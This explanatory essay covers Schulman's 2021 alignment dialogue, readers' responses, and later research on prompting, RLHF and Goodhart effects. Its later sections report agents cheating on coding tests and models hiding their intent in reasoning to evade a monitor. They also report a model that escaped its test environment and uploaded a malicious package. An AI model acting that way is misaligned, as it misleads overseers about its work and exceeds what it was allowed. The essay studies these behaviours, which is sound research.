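# John Schulman's "Frequent arguments about alignment" and the responses to it

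## The post, its author and the readers it was written for

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, especially where that is hard to measure. People in the field usually contrast alignment research with capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more, whatever they are used for. In June 2021 John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, wrote *Frequent arguments about alignment*, a short dialogue about whether alignment research deserves separate effort. It appeared on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of alignment, and on LessWrong, the larger discussion site connected to it.

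The dialogue has two speakers. The Skeptic doubts the value of alignment research and the Advocate wants more of it. Schulman mostly endorses the Advocate, but adds that the Skeptic "isn't a strawman and makes some decent points". They argue over three questions:

- Does alignment come automatically as models get smarter?
- Is alignment research distinct from capabilities research?
- Is it worth doing alignment research now, before very powerful models exist?

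Schulman says he wrote the post to save good answers for reuse when the subject comes up, and to prepare people who work on safety and alignment for pushback when they pitch their work. The immediate readers are therefore alignment researchers. The Skeptic's lines come mostly from Schulman's conversations with people who work on machine learning but don't specialise in safety.

Schulman belonged partly to both groups. In 2021 he led an OpenAI team that developed and applied reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system tries things and receives rewards for the results. He was already well known among machine learning researchers for PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. His team was then trying to make language models more truthful and better at reasoning, which was a fairly recent change of focus. In a May 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *John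 Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, he recalled that he was unsure about language models after OpenAI's GPT-2 and redirected the team only after GPT-3.

Avery Pan, Beth Barnes, Jacob Hilton and Jan Leike commented on drafts of the post. Barnes, Hilton and Leike worked on alignment. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, summarised the post in his weekly digest, the Alignment Newsletter, on 26 June 2021. He was especially pleased that the arguments were about the models people were actually using.

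### What a language model was in mid-2021

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was the best-known example. OpenAI trained it on a large amount of text, mostly from the internet, by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. This kind of training maximises the sum of log p(next token | all earlier tokens) over the training text. A model scores about −0.69 on a token if it gave that token a probability of 0.5, and about −4.6 if it gave it 0.01. This log probability is the "logprob" that the Advocate mentions in the dialogue.

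Researchers call the product a base model. Schulman told Patel that it can generate text resembling random web pages and take on all kinds of personas. It continues text and has no settled role as an assistant. A person who typed only a question into a base model might get more questions back, since web pages often contain lists of questions. ChatGPT did not exist when Schulman wrote the post; OpenAI released it in November 2022.

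Much of the dialogue concerns how to turn such a model into one that does what its users want. The lightest method is prompting, which steers the model through its input text without changing its weights. The user writes an opening whose most likely continuation is the output they want. To get a translation, for example, the user might write three sentences with their translations, then a fourth without one, and let the model continue the text. The Skeptic's example is a prompt that sets up a conversation with "a wise and benevolent AI advisor".

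Fine-tuning goes further and changes the model's weights. In the simplest version, developers collect examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions paired with good human answers, and continue training the model on that much smaller set. Even a few examples can have a large effect. Schulman told Patel that early versions of the ChatGPT model, when asked to send an email or call an Uber, would claim to have done so. He said that training on about 30 examples of the model explaining that it could not do such things mostly fixed the problem, including for abilities that the examples did not cover.

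Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a more elaborate kind of fine-tuning. The usual recipe runs as follows:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt.
2. A person judges which answer is better.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments. It gives each answer a score r, and its estimate of the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). A lead of one point corresponds to a chance of about 73%.
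4. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its own answers earn higher scores. Developers can collect new judgments on the improved answers and go round again.

In RLHF the model learns from its own attempts, whereas in simple fine-tuning it learns to copy somebody else's text. Schulman saw a practical advantage in this, because even excellent human-written answers are hard for a model to fit exactly when it may not be capable of producing them. ChatGPT therefore needed several rounds of work on the model's own output. RLHF had a short record in mid-2021, and the Skeptic names summarisation as its biggest showcase up to then.

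### How readers received it

Most commenters agreed with the post, and several thanked Schulman for putting familiar arguments clearly. Their agreement is weak evidence of how persuasive other readers would find the arguments, because readers of the Alignment Forum mostly already accepted that alignment was important. One commenter asked whether Schulman could publish the piece for readers outside the influence of the rationalist and effective altruist communities, where much of the early interest in alignment came from. At another point, a reader's suggestion led Schulman to add a sentence pointing to a proposal for alignment research on existing models.

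Another commenter objected that the Skeptic gets one paragraph on each question while the Advocate gets three to six times as much. The commenter also said that the Advocate always has the last word, and that the Skeptic can come across as the person who hasn't thought about it much. A rough word count mostly supports the claim about length. The Advocate has about five times the Skeptic's space on the first question, twice on the second and a little over three times on the third. The commenter wanted equal lengths and a changing order, with the Skeptic sometimes replying to the Advocate.

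The objection matters more for rehearsing arguments than for storing answers, which is a reason to write them out at length. A researcher rehearsing for real pushback needs to know what a good skeptic would say next, and the dialogue stops before that point every time. Schulman did end the post by asking readers for better critiques on the Skeptic's behalf. One commenter responded with an exchange in which the Skeptic speaks three times and presses the same point against successive replies, although the Advocate still speaks last.

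In December 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns published the results of a small pilot survey that tested eight introductions to AI safety directly on machine learning researchers. They randomly selected researchers who had published at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, three leading machine learning conferences, in 2021. About 28 people took part. They all went through the introductions in the same order and rated each on seven-point scales for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

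Besides Schulman's post, the set contained three pieces by machine learning academics: the opening of Jacob Steinhardt's blog series *More Is Different for AI*, an essay by Sam Bowman addressed to language researchers, and a short 2014 piece by Stuart Russell. It also included Gates's own talk about researchers' views of AI. The other three pieces, by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, were introductions that people already worried about AI risk tended to admire. In the table, "=" joins materials that the results grouped together.

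| Measure | Approximate order, highest first |
|---|---|
| Liked | Steinhardt > Gates > Schulman = Russell = Bowman > Christiano = Cotra > Carlsmith |
| Agreed with | Steinhardt > Bowman = Schulman = Gates = Russell > Cotra = Carlsmith |
| Found informative | Steinhardt > Gates > Bowman > Cotra = Christiano = Schulman = Russell > Carlsmith |
| All three combined | Steinhardt > Gates = Bowman > Schulman = Russell > Christiano > Cotra > Carlsmith |

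The post tied with Russell's piece for fourth of eight overall. It did best on agreement, where only Steinhardt's series ranked higher (the agreement ranking omits Christiano), and worst on informativeness. Plausibly, respondents found the post sensible but already knew much of what was in it. Their written remarks are consistent with this. Respondents repeatedly complained that the materials as a whole were too philosophical or speculative and dwelt too much on existential risk, and they wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence. Most of these complaints hardly apply to Schulman's post, which is by a working researcher and is about GPT-3 and fine-tuning, though it reports no experiments of its own.

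Still, the survey gives little evidence about whether the post persuades. Respondents rated how much they liked and agreed with each text, but were not asked whether it had changed their minds. Readers of the results noticed that this favours uncontroversial writing. Steinhardt's series, which won, spends little time on AI risk, and a reader can agree with all of it without changing what they do. Respondents could also see who had written each text, and a cofounder of OpenAI may well get a more patient hearing than an unknown author with the same arguments. One reader proposed swapping the names in a follow-up, but the pilot had no such control. Gates was also both an organiser and one of the authors under review. With 28 respondents and a single reading order, the gap between fourth place and second means very little. Carlsmith's talk came last or joint last on every measure, and that result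 looks more reliable.

### Schulman after 2021

Later in 2021 Schulman co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a paper that set out research problems for the machine learning community, with Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini and Steinhardt. At OpenAI, he worked on WebGPT, a model that browsed the web to answer questions, and then led the creation of ChatGPT. By the time of the Patel interview in May 2024, he led post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a usable assistant through fine-tuning and RLHF.

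Leike, who had commented on the 2021 draft and had since become OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned that same month, and Schulman took over the role. In August 2024 Schulman left for Anthropic, a rival company, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival LLM developer Anthropic* reported. He denied that OpenAI had given alignment research too little support. In a statement quoted in CRN's *OpenAI Co-Founder Jumps To AI Rival Anthropic To 'Gain New Perspectives'*, he said its leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area".

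Six months later Schulman moved again, to the startup of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, as Fortune (2025) reported in February. The startup was Thinking Machines, where he was chief scientist as of September 2026. The research there has stayed close to the methods in the dialogue. The company's research blog, *Connectionism*, lists Schulman as lead author of a September 2025 post on LoRA, an efficient form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

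Schulman's fullest later remarks on the three questions come from the 2024 interview. On the first, Schulman said that bigger models learn many concepts of what people find helpful, and even "complex moral theories", without special effort. But a model could adopt a different morality just as easily, so developers still need a fairly long document to specify the one they want. That is close to the Advocate's position in 2021. Schulman sounded calmer about danger than the Advocate, who had warned that models would eventually be able to deceive people intentionally. Schulman said that RLHF "does feel very safe", because the model's only aim is to produce text that people approve of. Schulman was less sure about long tasks involving tools, and thought that an open-ended instruction such as "make money" might lead to nefarious behaviour.

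Schulman gave the Skeptic some support on the second question. He said that better pre-training and better post-training can partly substitute for each other if one judges models by a single number, such as how often people prefer their answers. This supports the Skeptic less than it might seem to, because post-training includes a good deal of product polish as well as alignment.

On the third, Schulman told Patel that understanding of these systems was "still rudimentary in a lot of ways". Schulman said developers might need to slow down and coordinate if human-level AI arrived much sooner than expected. When Patel asked what they would be waiting for, Schulman replied, "I don't have a good answer to that." Schulman saw no need yet to fear training models on long tasks, because it was still hard to get them to do anything coherent.

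That reassurance is now out of date, because Thinking Machines has taken a position on alignment as a company. *The Future Worth Building Is Human* (2026) includes a section on "decentralized alignment" and objects that most AI comes from a few places and then stays fixed, with little influence from the people it serves. The document carries the company's name, so it is uncertain how much of it is Schulman's own view. In September 2026 Schulman joined two other researchers on Patel's podcast for *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. He said that models can write "way more code than a person", and that their remaining weakness was in judgment and in checking their own work.

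## Does alignment come automatically as models get smarter?

In *Frequent arguments about alignment*, the Skeptic answers yes, or close to it. The argument has three steps:

1. A sufficiently powerful language model will learn the concepts that good behaviour requires. It will learn how human smiles differ from human wellbeing, for instance, and how the truth differs from common misconceptions.
2. A suitable prompt, such as the one that sets up the wise AI advisor, can call on that knowledge.
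3. Alignment therefore gets easier as models improve, and developers need good prompts rather than a separate field of research.

The Skeptic only implies the last part. The smiles example reflects an old worry that an AI system rewarded for making people smile might find ways to do so that benefit nobody. If the system had no concept of wellbeing, no instruction could correct it. Step 1 addresses that worry, and the Advocate is willing to accept that step. The Advocate replies that a model won't necessarily act on what it has learned, that prompting is an unreliable form of training, and that smarter models bring new problems.

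### Knowing and acting

In this argument, a model "knows" something if the information is in its weights and some input would bring it out, even if the model doesn't normally use it. GPT-3's training rewarded it for predicting text, including text that was wrong. Suppose 70% of the web pages on some question give the same wrong answer. Making the model better at prediction doesn't fix this, because a model that predicts those pages perfectly will give the wrong answer a probability of 0.7, even if it has everything it needs to work out the right one.

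The Skeptic's natural response is to change the prompt so that the model predicts a better-informed author, as the AI advisor is meant to do. But the model then predicts how people write about wise advisors, so its advice is only as good as those people's ideas of wisdom. One commenter on the post conceded that calling up a "wise old man" from literature or Reddit might end badly, but thought tighter control might still work if the prompt specified much more carefully what sort of writer to imitate. The commenter also suggested "microscope AI", which means studying a trained model to learn what it has learned, without letting it act. The commenter said all of this would take more alignment research, and so defended prompting but not step 3.

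The same commenter thought that the Advocate undersold step 1. Human language is full of human abstractions, so a model that learns to predict language may learn them too. The commenter called this a potentially strong version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learning systems tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts. It would also make models easier to understand, since people think in words but not in pixels. This is an advantage for alignment, but it doesn't refute the Advocate's reply, because a model with a good concept of honesty can also use it to write a convincing liar.

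### Choosing a prompt is a kind of training

The Advocate next replies that nobody finds a good prompt just by thinking. Developers have to try candidates on a set of inputs and keep the one that works best. They are then using data to select the system's behaviour, which is training, and the Advocate thinks it is a poor way to train.

The post cites *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021), which measured how well people can choose prompts when they have very little data. Its main test was recall of facts, such as where a person was born. The test covered 41 kinds of fact, with up to 16 prompt wordings for each, and nine models with 82 million to 175 billion weights. The researchers chose a wording using only five solved examples. One of their two selection methods, cross-validation, hid each example in turn and checked how well the model predicted it from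 the other four. They then compared the chosen wording with the best one, which they identified from a larger set of held-out cases, as earlier work had done.

The chosen prompts were 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the best ones and closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best. For most model sizes, selection had about a 56% chance of beating a prompt picked at random, and about a quarter of the time it lowered accuracy by around 13 points. Using up to 40 examples did not consistently improve results in the models small enough to test. Selection also became less reliable as models grew, and with the largest GPT-3 the chosen prompt was sometimes 40% worse than average. This last result counts against the Skeptic's expectation that prompting gets easier with scale.

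Suppose a developer tests 20 prompts on 100 cases each, and every prompt is truly 60% accurate. Each measured score will typically be off by about 5 points, because √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will appear about 69% accurate by luck, and the developer will report a 9-point improvement that doesn't exist. Testing on 1,000 cases would shrink the false gain to about 3 points, but would take ten times as much data. Choosing a prompt this way also wastes most of the data, since picking one out of 20 conveys at most log₂ 20, or 4.3, bits of information. Fine-tuning can use the same cases to adjust billions of weights.

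Perez and colleagues support the Advocate more on the need for data than on the superiority of fine-tuning, because they found that fine-tuning also needs enough data to check the result. They used the same selection methods and 32 examples to choose settings for ADAPET, a fine-tuning method. The chosen settings averaged 73.0 to 73.4 on a set of language tasks, slightly below the 73.9 for an average choice and well below the 77.2 for the best.

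### Better methods and Goodhart's law

If some final training step is unavoidable, developers should pick a good one. The Advocate proposes three methods:

- **Imitating experts.** Fine-tune the model on high-quality answers from people the developers trust.
- **Optimising the right objective.** Reward the model for what people want, such as a truthful answer, which is usually hard to measure. This takes reinforcement learning.
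- **Using models to help the judges.** In debate, for example, two models argue opposing sides in front of a person. The Advocate also mentions models that retrieve evidence for human judges, as an early version of the idea.

The long comment's objection to adding an explicit optimisation step applies most directly to the second of these methods. The commenter saw an advantage in the mismatch between how language models are trained and how people use them. Nobody has optimised a base model to look helpful, so when it does look helpful, that is fairly reliable evidence. Once developers train the model to score well on helpfulness, the score is no longer reliable.

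This is Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." The British economist Charles Goodhart expressed the core idea in a 1975 article on monetary policy. The objection is strong because the Advocate partly agrees with it. In the last reply, the Advocate warns that smarter models will be better at gaming reward functions, for example by seeming insightful while being the opposite. A model that only predicts text has no such reward to game, so the Advocate's remedy makes possible the danger the Advocate describes. Prompting doesn't avoid the problem entirely, though, because choosing prompts by their test scores also turns a measure into a target.

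Schulman later helped to measure the effect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgments, optimised language models against the proxies, and tracked the gold score. They tried reinforcement learning and also best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

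R = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the outputs have moved from the original model's (it is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions). The constant α describes the early gain and β how fast the proxy's errors eat into it. The gold score therefore peaks at d = α/2β, and by d = α/β the whole gain is gone. Reinforcement learning showed a similar rise and fall.

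Part of this is the lucky-prompt effect on a larger scale, which Gao and colleagues call regressional Goodhart. If a proxy equals the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the expected share of an apparent lead that is real is Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)). In the illustration, all the prompts were equally good, so the share was zero. If their true accuracies had varied by about as much as the noise, roughly half of any lead would have been real. This effect alone can slow the true score's rise but can't make it fall. Gao and colleagues saw it fall, so something worse than ordinary noise also contributed.

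Their results give mixed support to the Advocate's claim about smarter models. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights reached their best gold scores at almost the same distance from the original model, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. These results do not show larger models exploiting a reward more, but two model sizes from the GPT-3 era are weak evidence of a trend.

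More human judgments help, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the amount of useful optimisation, measured in KL divergence, grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons in the training data. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million would only double it. The paper's formula very closely fitted experiments with proxies of up to 4 billion weights. This suggests that developers can keep optimisation within safe limits, but that they would need far more data to widen those limits.

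### Prompted and fine-tuned models compared

The first large test of the Advocate's methods came nine months after the post. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, including Schulman, created InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3 on human-written answers and then applying RLHF. Human raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-weight GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt with examples.

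On the reward scale used in RLHF, those two percentages correspond to leads of about 1.7 and 0.9 points, which suggests that the good prompt closed about half the gap. Fine-tuning closed the rest, and for the 175-billion-weight InstructGPT it took less than 2% of the computing power used in GPT-3's original training.

InstructGPT is also relevant to the distinction between what a model knows and how it acts. On tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It was also more truthful on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, although the smallest version did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. But the training had side effects, including a small, harmless case of Goodhart's law. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately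 predict it. Ouyang and colleagues had told their raters to reward humility, and suspected that the raters had ended up rewarding hedging.

The Skeptic's best evidence came from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), which compared base models with their fine-tuned versions, token by token. For 77.7% of the tokens a fine-tuned model produced, the base model ranked the same token first. The large differences were mostly in style and safety warnings. The researchers then gave base models a prompt called URIAL, which contained general instructions and three example answers, and AI judges rated the results from 1 to 5. With URIAL, the base version of Llama-2-70B scored 4.74, against 4.67 for the version Meta had tuned with RLHF. The smaller Llama-2-7B with URIAL fell short of its tuned version, so prompting seemed to catch up with tuning as base models improved,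 which the Skeptic had predicted.

That trend did not hold across a wider set of models. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on MT-Bench, which scores answers to an opening question and a follow-up out of ten.

| Model | Opening question, URIAL | Opening question, fine-tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, fine-tuned |
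|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Part of the gap on follow-ups came from URIAL's examples, which showed only single exchanges, and adding two-part examples helped. The settings for sampling text also explained part of URIAL's original success. The comparison is not a clean test of scale, because companies also improved their fine-tuning between Llama-2 and Llama-3. Still, prompting did not make fine-tuning unnecessary as base models got better. Lin and colleagues themselves did not recommend replacing fine-tuning everywhere, and said coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need it. URIAL also moved much of the alignment effort into the prompt, since its three answers took careful human work and had a style modelled partly on ChatGPT.

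### Do more capable models cheat more?

Recent studies of reward hacking mostly use programming tasks, where an agent can pass the tests without solving the problem. Most of them look at tests the agent sees while working rather than at the reward during training, so they measure behavior similar but not identical to what the Advocate predicted.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests to contradict the written task, so an agent could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5, the strongest they tested, cheated on 76% of one set of realistic software tasks. Within Anthropic's Claude family, however, newer models cheated less than an older one.

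The study also provides the best support for the commenter's case for tighter prompting. On simpler, single-file problems, strict instructions to stop and report flawed tests cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%, but on the realistic tasks a strict prompt cut it only from 66% to 54%. These models had already been fine-tuned, so even the larger drop doesn't show that prompting can replace fine-tuning.

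Two other benchmarks do not find that cheating rises with capability. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found no significant trend in cheating over time in an updated comparison that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less as they became more capable, but Gabor and colleagues could not rule out that the cheating had moved to harder problems. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between an agent's scores on visible and hidden tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though never zero. This measure probably makes strong models look better by comparison, since a weak model can fail hidden tests without cheating. The gap also widened on longer tasks, so stronger models may lose some of their advantage as people give them bigger jobs.

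Two papers help to explain why these trends conflict. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, cautions against inferring an effect of scale from cheating rates across models, because the models also differ in training and prompting. It cites one closer comparison, in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero, a variant tuned with reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. This fits the commenter's fear of optimisation better than an explanation based on intelligence alone. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a study of how models represent their evaluators, offers some support for both explanations. In one environment, hacking appeared only above a certain model size, alongside a measurable ability to model the evaluator. Instruction-tuned models also showed more of that ability than their base versions,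 although their safety training partly kept them from using it.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how easily capable models can still start cheating, though it does not measure a trend with capability. Its 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test and explicit instructions not to cheat. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, about a third of the agents that saw one went on to cheat. If text from a teammate can so easily undo an instruction that agents usually follow when working alone, a well-chosen prompt is a weak guarantee of good behaviour.

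Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Capable models therefore don't inevitably cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain the result, which would favour the Advocate. However, Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and in another study that Vaid discusses, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

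The Advocate's final warning is that models will eventually be able to deceive people intentionally. On this point, Vaid describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who used a monitor that could detect cheating by reading a model's written reasoning. When they added the monitor's verdict to the training reward and optimised hard, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intention.

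## Is alignment research distinct from capabilities research?

The Skeptic doubts that alignment research is distinct from capabilities research. Much of what people call alignment or safety research could just as easily have come from someone trying to make a product work well. For example, RLHF could improve email autocomplete, and its main showcase, summarisation, was a long-standing problem with no special link to safety. If alignment means getting models to do what we really want, the Skeptic asks, isn't the rest of AI research about that too?

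In *Frequent arguments about alignment*, the Advocate concedes that nobody can fully disentangle the two. Fine-tuning GPT-3 to follow instructions is a case study in alignment, and it also has many commercial uses. The Advocate still thinks the distinction is useful. There are three senses in which the two kinds of research might be distinct:

- **Techniques.** They might use different methods. The Advocate mostly gives this up.
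- **Incentives.** Companies might neglect alignment if they simply took the quickest route to a better product. The Advocate thinks they would, especially on hard problems such as aligning superhuman models. Alignment therefore needs a research community that values it, and teams inside companies to champion it.
- **Effects.** They might push AI in different directions. The Advocate says alignment advances make it easier to pursue hard-to-measure goals, such as being truthful. Capabilities advances sometimes help with that too, but they also increase the damage a model can do when somebody gives it a bad goal, such as maximising clicks on adverts.

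The claim about effects does not fit RLHF very well, because RLHF makes hard-to-measure goals easier to pursue whether or not they are good. A reward model learns whatever its raters prefer. A political campaign, for example, could pay people to pick the more persuasive of two messages, then train a model on their choices with the same method that makes an assistant more truthful.

### Who was working on RLHF?

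In a comment on the post, Shah went further than the Advocate on incentives, arguing that even the parts of alignment research that are "just capabilities" didn't seem to happen by default. He said that people who wanted to work on alignment had done the vast majority of this work, at least with large models. Ideally, he argued, people building AI products would have developed RLHF themselves, but they didn't seem to be doing so. Schulman was wary of reading too much into this, "since it might be a historical accident".

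The history of RLHF fits Shah's description. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, started work on it at OpenAI in 2017. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real human feedback from the start instead of a simulation. Another safety researcher, Geoffrey Irving, built a larger team to apply the method to language models. Christiano later took over that team, which produced the summarisation work. The Skeptic's best example of ordinary product research therefore came from people working on alignment.

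Still, this is one group of colleagues at one company, and few other organisations had language models of that size. Schulman's caution was reasonable. After ChatGPT, RLHF also became a normal part of building chatbots, so the gap in incentives closed quickly.

Another commenter pointed out that Shah's observation could support either side. If alignment researchers developed RLHF before companies would have, they also gave companies a commercially useful method early. The commenter thought the answer depended on whether RLHF enabled more alignment work or more capabilities work, and leaned towards alignment.

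### Did RLHF mainly speed up AI?

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended his earlier work on RLHF against the charge that it did more harm than good. He mainly argued that researchers need to build basic solutions before they can study how those solutions fail. More ambitious proposals such as debate also train models on expensive human judgments, so they build directly on RLHF. He thought the commercial effect had been small because imitation learning worked nearly as well. He also thought that holding RLHF back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, with a more abrupt catch-up later.

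A critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which had come out two months earlier. The critic estimated that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research. Christiano replied that the chat format and easy access mattered more, and that people hadn't noticed how good the underlying models already were.

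Christiano also objected that if every notable event in AI got credit on this scale, the effects would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment. The critic replied that the $10 billion was a share of perhaps $200 to $500 billion of total AI investment in 2023, or 2 to 5%. Christiano accepted this and added, in the critic's favour, that the variances of independent effects add up, so if investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, there is room for 100 separate causes worth $10 billion each (100 × 10² = 100²). He guessed that skipping the ChatGPT release would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. The critic thought the $10 billion would do several times more to speed up AI than average AI spending, and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to competition between companies.

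These guesses are about ChatGPT as a whole, and RLHF is responsible for only part of its effects. Commenters looked for comparisons that would better isolate the role of RLHF. One was between OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI used reinforcement learning only on the second, but the models' training data may also have differed. The critic also cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, and blamed its aggressive behaviour on the lack of RLHF, relying on another person's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

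InstructGPT is better evidence because it outperformed a much larger GPT-3, which makes it hard to call the whole fine-tuning process commercially minor. But part of that improvement came from imitating human-written answers, which fits Christiano's view that RLHF itself was replaceable.

One commenter argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, the alignment researchers' work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters even if it would have happened eventually, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He was right on both points, but defenders of RLHF who count an earlier start on safety as a benefit must also count the earlier start on products as a harm.

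While arguing that others would have developed the method, Christiano mentioned that Schulman's team built ChatGPT. The critic replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety, so he was a poor example of what product developers would have done.

Christiano did not think that every improvement to RLHF counts as alignment research. He wanted researchers to show that their work addresses an important failure, such as answers that human judges can't easily check, or a model that has learned what people want but does something else. So the same technique can be alignment research in one project and product development in another. This is a better answer to the Skeptic than the Advocate's, because it allows for overlap in techniques and still gives a way to judge particular projects.

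### The dispute over WebGPT and InstructGPT

Such a test is hard to apply in practice. In 2022 Jacob Hilton, who had commented on Schulman's draft, estimated that OpenAI had about 30 people doing alignment research. A critic thought the full-time equivalent was closer to 10. Much of the disagreement was about whether to count projects such as WebGPT and InstructGPT, which the critic considered mainly capabilities work.

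Hilton had led WebGPT, which cited the web pages behind its answers. He said he aimed to explore truthfulness and scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people judge work they could not reliably judge on their own. The citations helped because a judge could check the sources without researching the whole question. The critic focused on the use of reinforcement learning to train a model to act on the internet, and expected the project to encourage others to build more dangerous versions.

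How the team spent its time supports Hilton's account of its aims. Its contractors worked from a 17-page manual and spent an average of ten minutes on each comparison. Hilton estimated that careful data collection took about a third of the project's effort, or two-thirds including the work on citations. However, this is evidence of the researchers' intentions, and the critic was mostly worried about the consequences. Another participant similarly said that someone can think InstructGPT's net effect was to boost capabilities without accusing its creators of wanting that.

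The critic was right about where the industry was going. Companies now routinely give models access to the web and other tools, and some models have broken out of their test environments. One of Anthropic's models uploaded a malicious package to a public Python library, as Gangwar (2026) recounts in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. It is much less clear that WebGPT made a difference, because web search is an obvious addition to a chatbot. Christiano thought at the time that nearly all the acceleration came from popular products and larger models.

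### Can anyone measure the overlap?

One commenter on Schulman's post thought the difference from capabilities research was clearer for conceptual research, such as work on what it means for a system to seek power or be directed towards a goal. The commenter said this work rarely helps capabilities but is crucial for understanding the risks. It is probably the best example of research that is distinct in all three senses, since few companies would pay for it to improve a product.

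Conceptual work is hard to check without experiments, but experiments overlap with capabilities research. Christiano wanted researchers to create controlled examples of dangerous behaviour, such as an agent that cooperates until it has a chance to seize control of its reward. A commenter replied that the most realistic examples would have to get their abilities the same way a future dangerous system would, so creating them could advance capabilities.

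In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues tried to measure the overlap between alignment and capabilities research. The senior author was Dan Hendrycks, Schulman's co-author on *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. The team collected many language models' scores on standard capability tests and reduced them to one number per model, the first principal component. This is the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between models, in this case about three-quarters of it. They then measured how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by this number.

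Scores on several well-known safety benchmarks closely tracked models' general capabilities. The correlation was roughly 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests models on common misconceptions, and for ETHICS, which tests moral judgments. A company could raise its scores on these benchmarks just by building a more capable model, then present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues called this safetywashing. On other benchmarks, more capable models did no better or did worse.

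Calibration shows how much the choice of measure can matter. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. Suppose a weak model is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24. A strong model that is right 95% of the time and always gives 99% confidence is overconfident, yet it scores about 0.05, mostly because it is right more often. Ren and colleagues therefore preferred measures that isolate calibration.

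Their method is a good check on benchmarks but a poor test of whether research is about alignment. Truthfulness still matters even though stronger models are more truthful. Companies with stronger models may also do more fine-tuning, which would raise the correlation. A fairer test would compare the same underlying model before and after a technique is applied. InstructGPT mostly passes that test on truthfulness.

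### Why have a separate team?

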